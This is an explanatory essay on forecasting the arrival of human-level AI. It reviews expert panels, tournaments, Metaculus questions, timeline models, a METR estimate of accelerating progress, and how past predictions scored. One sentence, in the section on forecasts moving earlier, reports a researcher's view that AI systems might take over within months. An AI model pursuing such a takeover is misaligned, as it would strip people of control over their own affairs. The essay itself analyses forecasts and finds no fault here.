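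Planning without a stated date still involves an assumption about the date. Suppose a labour ministry decides to act once unemployment among office workers starts to rise. Better unemployment insurance, more places on retraining courses and benefits that workers can take from job to job would need years of legislative and administrative work. The ministry is therefore assuming that job losses will build up slowly enough for it to catch up. That may be right, but an assumption nobody has written down is unlikely to be checked.

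Aryeh Englander raised a related point in a comment on the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that risk forecasts were too unreliable to use and also that restricting AI development was unnecessary. If the forecasts are that unreliable, Englander asked, how can anyone be confident that restrictions aren't needed? Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in the essay, arguing that in a liberal democracy, whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to justify doing so, and that a guess is not enough. That is a reasonable burden of proof, but it doesn't make doing nothing a neutral choice, because a government that waits for proof acts as if the danger were small or far away.

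An individual's silence is closer to neutral than a government's, and sometimes it is better than giving a number. Even numbers with no basis easily sway people, and a famous researcher's date is likely to sway them more. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked subjects what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

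Narayanan and Kapoor worry that estimates in forecasting tournaments could converge without anyone having learned anything new. One large tournament on extinction risk rewarded participants partly for predicting each other's answers, and later forecasters can easily start from its published medians. A researcher whose date would only repeat what others have said adds nothing by giving it. Everyone else can avoid the problem by writing down an estimate before looking at other people's.

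### Ways to answer without naming one year

A range avoids most of the problems with a single year. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that listeners don't hold a range against the speaker. In all but one of their studies, people were at least somewhat more inclined to adopt an adviser's forecast over their own if the adviser included a confidence interval. But a range needs a probability to be useful, because someone who says "between 2030 and 2100" could mean a 50% chance or a 95% chance.

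A conditional forecast suits researchers who think the date depends on choices that people haven't made yet. They might give one probability for human-level AI by 2040 if spending on computing keeps growing and another if governments restrict the largest training runs. Sarma and colleagues recommend this form because a government can't tell from an ordinary forecast how its own decisions would change the odds. Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because only one of the conditions will come true.

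Researchers can also say what would change their minds, as many of Field and colleagues' interviewees did. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would call for rethinking any plan that assumes long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI doing more than half of AI research. They advise against tying automatic responses to such signs, since AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, without much change in policy. People tend to argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it.

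People who object to probabilities altogether can state their ignorance separately. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains how with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because you have seen one, and at most 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. Lohn calls the lower figure "belief" and the upper one "plausibility". You might give a single probability of 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that would hide how much you don't know.

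Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: how certain they are that an event will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. For human-level AI by 2040, a researcher might answer 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The belief would be 0.2 and the plausibility 0.9 (the belief plus the 0.7 for "don't know"), which means the researcher has some evidence for it and very little against it. Lohn wrote about catastrophes, but the method also works for dates, and it is more honest than a single figure from someone who feels ignorant. However, the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, needs a single probability and can't grade these answers as given, so a forecaster who always puts most of the weight on "don't know" can never do badly.

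Anonymity eases the fear of headlines and some of the pressure from employers. Most of Ford's interviewees gave a year on condition that they not be named. But readers can't take a forecaster's interests into account without knowing who the forecaster is, and an anonymous forecaster can't build a public reputation. An organiser can solve the reputation problem by tracking each person's forecasts under a code name and publishing the scores.

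## Panels, tournaments and groups that publish numbers

Organisers of forecasting tournaments and panels keep records of how well forecasters do. Most surveys ask only once, and respondents never learn how well they did. To score forecasters, organisers have to write down in advance how to decide each question. Forecasters can usually revise their numbers as news arrives, and many organisers ask for written reasons so that readers can see what a forecast depends on.

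The rule for resolving a forecast is easiest to write when someone other than the organisers will settle the matter. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, and mathematicians can check a proof. Nobody has similar authority to say when AI has reached human level, so organisers have had to appoint a judge or write a list of tests. Either choice affects the dates forecasters give.

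### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. Participants forecast alone and then argued in teams, and each team summarized its members' main arguments.

The organisers asked how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median superforecaster gave about 1%, 21% and 75%. Another question used a list of tests instead of Bostrom's judgement, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a person.

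The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these numbers are now mainly useful as a baseline.

### Who sits on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is LEAP, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year study. At its launch in November 2025, it had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), sets out monthly surveys that record what panelists believe and why.

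Sarma and colleagues contrast one-off surveys with panels that question the same experts repeatedly. When the same people answer each time, a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in the sample. Sarma and colleagues think this could help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence. They also describe the older Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own to move towards a consensus.

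Wave 2 used "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who answered, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks. More than half were economists or policy researchers, whereas everyone in AI Impacts' survey had published at an AI venue. If the two surveys' dates differ, that may simply be because different kinds of experts answered.

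### What the panel forecast in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 8 from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The overall chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2050 is about 40%, allowing for the possibility that it never does. The institute's heading for this result gave "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which readers could easily take to mean a 50% chance.

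Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. Their median year, assuming it arrives by then, was 2047, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave 21% by 2050. The judges and some of the forecasters were different, but the chance by mid-century seems to have roughly doubled. The chance by 2100 hardly changed, from about 75% to 80%, so the main change is that superforecasters now expect AGI earlier in the century.

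A footnote to the results describes AGI as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. This is stricter than the definition in the main text, which requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional. The institute says it gave respondents the main-text definition, so the 2050 figure is best quoted with that one.

The panel also forecast METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The median forecast for when AI will reach an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters expect reliable work on day-long software tasks almost two decades before the panel's recognition of AGI, so they evidently don't think success in software will quickly carry over to every other office job.

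Experts expected the longest such task at the end of 2026 to take 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040, using a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Comparing the same people's answers also shows how many moved in each direction, which two separate samples could not. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

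The next two waves dealt with other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. Wave 10, which closed on 7 July 2026, covered health, wealth and happiness. The panel gave its AGI dates before that autumn's events, including the METR report that led other forecasters to change theirs.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

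In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the white paper originally reported as a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario.

In titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits a fellow forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake, and separates three questions that the report had confused:

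- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked the third question, but described the second in a footnote and reported the results in the main text as answers to the first.

The difference can be large. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The panelist would answer 23% to the first question. For the third, the expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, which is the best answer when the organiser scores by squared error, as LEAP does. Someone with the same expectations of the panel who answered 23% to the third question would think rapid progress only about 4% likely.

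Most panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many panelists answered which question, so we can't recover what they believed by correcting the report's wording.

The institute corrected the wording of the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, a researcher at the institute, defended asking about the panel because anyone can count its votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that one flawed question did not overturn them. The best remedy is to ask both kinds of question, as titotal suggested. The direct question would show what people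 believe, and the institute could score the answers to the one about the panel.

Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included robots in some homes that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option, though they could still predict that most of the panel would choose "slow" as the closest match.

The AGI question in Wave 8 is less confusing because it asks for a probability rather than a share of votes. But its dates still include the time it takes to convince most of the panel.

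### Metaculus and Sentinel

The public forecasting site Metaculus defines general AI with lists of tests. To count as "weakly general," a single system must be able to, among other things, complete the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) from an image and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to The Decoder, the system must also be able to explain how it works.

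Barnett (2020) poses the tougher question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Under its rules, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio and the judges ask difficult questions. It must also answer questions in many fields, write code, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The assembly test excludes systems limited to desk work.

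The October 2025 dates in the table come from the pages for Barnett's question and for Anthony (2020), which covers the weaker milestone. The later dates come from a Metaculus list from around mid-2026, when each question had at least 1,800 forecasters.

| Milestone | Median, October 2025 | Median, mid-2026 | Middle half of the forecast, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
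| General AI | June 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The date for general AI moved about two and a half years earlier. The late end of the range moved almost nine years earlier, from June 2045 to October 2036, so forecasters had come to see a late arrival as much less likely. The date for weakly general AI barely moved. One possible reason is that the rules require somebody to test and announce such a system, and developers have little reason to test a model that already does research mathematics on old video games and conversation contests.

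The median forecasts for Metaculus's "general AI" and LEAP's "AGI" are about twenty years apart, and the definitions explain only part of the gap. LEAP's definition covers nearly all non-physical work. Metaculus's requires passing a few demanding tests that developers could aim for directly, but it includes a robotics test, which LEAP's doesn't. The forecasters also differ, since anyone can join Metaculus, and people who expect AI to advance quickly may be keener to forecast it.

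Sentinel, a small forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, last changed its date for superhuman AI after the METR report, moving it from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

### Jobs if AI advances quickly

Some forecasters estimate the effects of rapid AI progress without having to say when it will come. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute and researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania surveyed economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public. Respondents estimated how far AI would advance and, separately, what would happen to growth, productivity, inequality and labor-force participation if progress were rapid.

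An economist who forecasts little change in employment might doubt that AI will improve much, or might expect very capable AI and think people will find other work. The two views call for different policies, so it helps to ask about AI progress separately from its effect on employment. The choice of measure also matters, because labor-force participation includes people who are looking for work and can stay steady at first while AI puts people out of their jobs.

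Metaculus forecasters expected 39.7% of the relevant US population to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in recent years. The middle half of the forecast ran from 17.7% to 55.6%, so even its upper end was below the current level. But only 28 people had answered, and they had chosen to forecast the aftermath of AGI, so this is weak evidence of what economists think.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median LEAP expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid up to 2030, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. These economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades, so 5% would be a historic change, but it is modest for a world in which machines could do almost any job.

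### How the AI Futures Project makes its forecasts

The AI Futures Project builds its own model partly because it found "nothing close to an expert consensus" in surveys and doubted that most experts had thought much about AGI. Its model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train AI, adjusted for better algorithms. At some level of effective compute, AI becomes an "Automated Coder", meaning the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Automation speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster and allows further automation. Each forecaster enters a range of values for the uncertain quantities, and repeated runs of the model produce a spread of dates.

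The hardest part is deciding how capable an Automated Coder has to be. The project first used METR's task lengths. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newer models had done better than they expected, and they now thought task lengths were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also changed the task length that an Automated Coder would need to handle, which the benchmark can't determine. He used his own judgement and cut it from three years of human work to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

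By August the team thought this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew which task length, if any, corresponded to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favourite, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

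The current uplift was very uncertain. A METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

The three forecasters' overall dates for the Automated Coder in August, assuming that companies went as fast as they technically could, were as follows.

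| Forecaster | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland largely agreed on how soon human-level AI could arrive but not on how late. The date by which Lifland saw a 90% chance of it was forty years after Kokotajlo's, although they had used the same model and discussed the same evidence.

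### METR's estimate and the November update

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), METR used an index that combines many test results into one score. Its main finding was that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

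METR concluded that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, and stressed that this was very uncertain.

Acceleration in AI progress is hard to define and measure. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants forecast the effects of a threefold acceleration. The organisers carefully defined this in terms of effective compute, but some participants' written answers suggested that they had understood it differently.

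Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimates that progress is 1.9 times as fast and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, this implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That put real events five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Either something unlikely had happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate was too high. The team mostly concluded that the model was wrong, and tried several other ways to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

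| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point gained on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
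| Use a simplified model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gave a later date when the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. Taking everything into account, every team member forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

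The agreement between the methods is less reassuring because several of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about its own work. An error in either would shift several dates together. The team warned that staff reports might be too optimistic. It also said that it had published quickly and might have made modelling mistakes, though it thought these unlikely to change the main conclusions.

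Others' forecasts moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also listed many sceptics.

### Would faster AI research lead to everything else?

Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that AI contributes less at Anthropic than it appears to, and that its contribution there is weak evidence of what it can do outside AI research.

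METR ruled out extra computing power for training models as a main cause of the speedup, but not extra computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would naturally let them run more experiments. In one published model that Tadepalli cites, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast, so much less of the speedup would be due to AI.

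Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported, which reached twelvefold in informal polls on the company's chat system. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI gave its own staff a similar choice, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure understates AI's total help because it excludes what GPT-5.2 already contributed. But GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, soon after METR's acceleration began, so it is a reasonable baseline for judging what has changed since. The larger problem is that the two companies' researchers may work differently.

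Google DeepMind's recovery also supports Tadepalli's view. If the race now depended on having better internal AI, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind, but DeepMind's newest public models have caught up. Tadepalli accepts that there is probably still a gap between the companies' unreleased models.

These arguments would make SAR less likely in 2027, but Tadepalli's main objection applies even if SAR arrives on time. METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, getting from SAR to TED-AI takes more research of the same kind, which a superhuman researcher would finish quickly. People who expect AGI much later usually dispute that step. They think AI will need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect however good the researcher is, so a faster pace inside Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds.

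The objection doesn't show that the step will be slow, and Tadepalli doesn't claim it does. A superhuman researcher might find ways to learn other kinds of work from much less data. The AI Futures Project also allows for some delay, since it calls SAR likely in 2027 but gives TED-AI only a 35% to 65% chance by the end of that year. LEAP's superforecasters seem to expect a much longer delay, since they put day-long software tasks in 2028 and AGI in 2047. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts had, but the forecasts he scored can't show how long this step will take.

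## How informal guesses and calibrated forecasts have scored

Nobody can score the 2047 date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey or LEAP's median of 2050 for many years, unless human-level AI arrives first. People can already score old guesses whose dates have passed, and forecasts of nearer events such as exam results, benchmark scores and company revenue. The old guesses all predicted human-level AI too early, since it still hasn't arrived. Most of the recent forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do expected slower progress than occurred.

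### The study of 95 old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong converted each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint if the prediction was a range, and the even-odds year if one was given. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "during this century".

The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing, and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones. Other researchers still repeat this result, including Sarma and colleagues in 2026.

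The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a misread spreadsheet. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the published data record how each person arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The label "expert authority", given to 62 predictions, roughly means that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained intuition. The comparison took it to mean that the predictor was an expert, so an AI researcher who gave an argument counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

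Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what the people did for a living.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People who work on AGI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's poll. But some of the groups are tiny, so a few more predictions could change their percentages a lot.

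AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a separate problem with the comparison to failed predictions, which is that failed predictions will tend to be short ones even if people's habits never change. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three batches of 10-year predictions have failed, but only two batches of 20-year predictions and one of 30-year predictions. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although these were only a third of the total. If the failed predictions look just like the full set, that suggests the later predictions differed from the earlier ones.

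AI Impacts also cleaned up the data, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It then added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. In this version, people writing before 2000 predicted that human-level AI was about as many years away as people writing after 2000 did.

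Forecasters who keep putting human-level AI the same number of years away aren't necessarily irrational, even though the wait should get shorter as time passes. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of it arriving in any given year will give even odds that it arrives within about 23 years, because 0.97²³ ≈ 0.5. If nothing they learn changes the 3%, they will say 23 years in both 1990 and 2010.

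The data count against the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait.

According to AI Impacts, median dates in surveys were roughly ten years later than the dates in public statements by similar people. All six public statements from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, sooner than most people in Michie's 1973 poll expected it. People who expect AI early are probably more likely to announce their predictions, though AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this shifts the typical date by less than a decade.

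### First results from the 2022 tournament

The organisers of the 2022 tournament can now score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group assigned to four AI results. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. For the squared errors in the table, each result counts as an event that either happened or didn't.

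| Result | Superforecasters | Squared error | Experts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

The averages in the bottom row are Brier scores, and both are much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

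Four questions are too few to rank the groups, especially since all four depended on how fast the same technology improved. Someone who believed every claim about AI would have scored almost perfectly on them. These forecasters also did not underestimate technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but machines captured only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

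Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate and may have beaten the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

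### Milestones that AI researchers dated

AI Impacts' surveys asked researchers about dozens of narrower milestones, and some of the dates they gave have now passed. About seven years after the 2016 survey, Alexander graded its 32 milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers' even-odds dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for another six. Their date for a machine that could write a high school history essay was 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Their worst miss was the video game *Angry Birds*. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by the time Alexander graded the forecasts, and it hadn't.

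The researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 did much worse. By 2023, AI had reached nine milestones before the dates they gave and none after. That count is a little unfair, because their earliest date was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. But they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, a level Alexander thinks an AI reached in 2019.

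Alexander suspects that the field did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because people choose a number of years that sounds right, and "hard but not impossible" sounds like about six years whenever someone asks. If AI reaches a milestone in 2023, a guess of "six years" looks good if it was made in 2016 but bad if it was made in 2022. The data partly support this. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, about half the six-year shift expected if people always gave the same number of years. The tendency to put human-level AI about two decades ahead, which Armstrong and Sotala found, may have a similar cause.

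The median forecasts from the 2016 survey were only slightly better than answering 50% to every question. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave them a Brier score of 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the forecasts had no strong bias toward dates that were too early or too late.

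Even that small advantage depends on how the forecasts are judged. According to the original analysis, ChatGPT had not earned high marks for a school essay, but Alexander said that it could. The StarCraft ruling was also disputed, because an AI had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the champions. Changing a few rulings raises the score to 0.24, almost the same as the score for always answering 50%.

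The largest misses have been in mathematics. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that AI would prove theorems fit for a top journal by 2066. By 2023, the even-odds date had moved up to about 2045. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the 2024 survey, in which the median forecast for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is about the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day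 that every step was valid. The proof came about 28 years before the date the survey gave.

Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A strict judge might therefore say that a person and a machine solved the problem together. The survey's date would still be wrong, because OpenAI had released an AI solution to another of the seven problems, about the equations of fluid flow, two months earlier.

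LEAP's experts came closer, partly because their question was easier. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published a year before Alpöge's proof, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Their forecast for that date has a squared error of 0.16. They were right that it would probably happen by 2040, but few can have expected it within a year.

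In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody could sensibly date. They argued that people are fairly good at forecasting progress that comes from steady work but not progress that needs a new insight, so forecasts that depend on insight need a much wider range of dates. A median of 2054 therefore doesn't by itself prove the researchers were badly calibrated. Someone who gave even odds by 2054 and a 15% chance by 2027 would have made a reasonable forecast, even though the result came early. But the researchers' median was decades too late for one of the hardest tasks on their list, while they had expected AI to master *Angry Birds* almost immediately. Alexander found almost no correlation between the order in which they expected AI to reach milestones and the order in which it did.

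### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year, in a survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the survey had 421 respondents, most of whom had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and that half expected HLMI by 2030.

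| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
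| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially for people who expected AI to advance unusually fast. The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect largely because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards forecast much higher scores. Without that news, the group's forecast would have been far too low.

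The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, the usual guess of a two- or threefold increase would have fallen well short of actual revenue, which grew almost fivefold.

Todd also scored his own forecasts, most of which he had made as a member of LEAP in August 2025. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd had been more optimistic about both tests than most of the panel.

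Todd did better on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Most panelists expected AI to reach about three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there that spring. Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right in October.

Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones in case the speedup didn't last. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. Low scores tend to grow multiplicatively, so doubling from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as doubling from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see the rise from 2% to 4% as almost nothing and expect the next one to be just as small.

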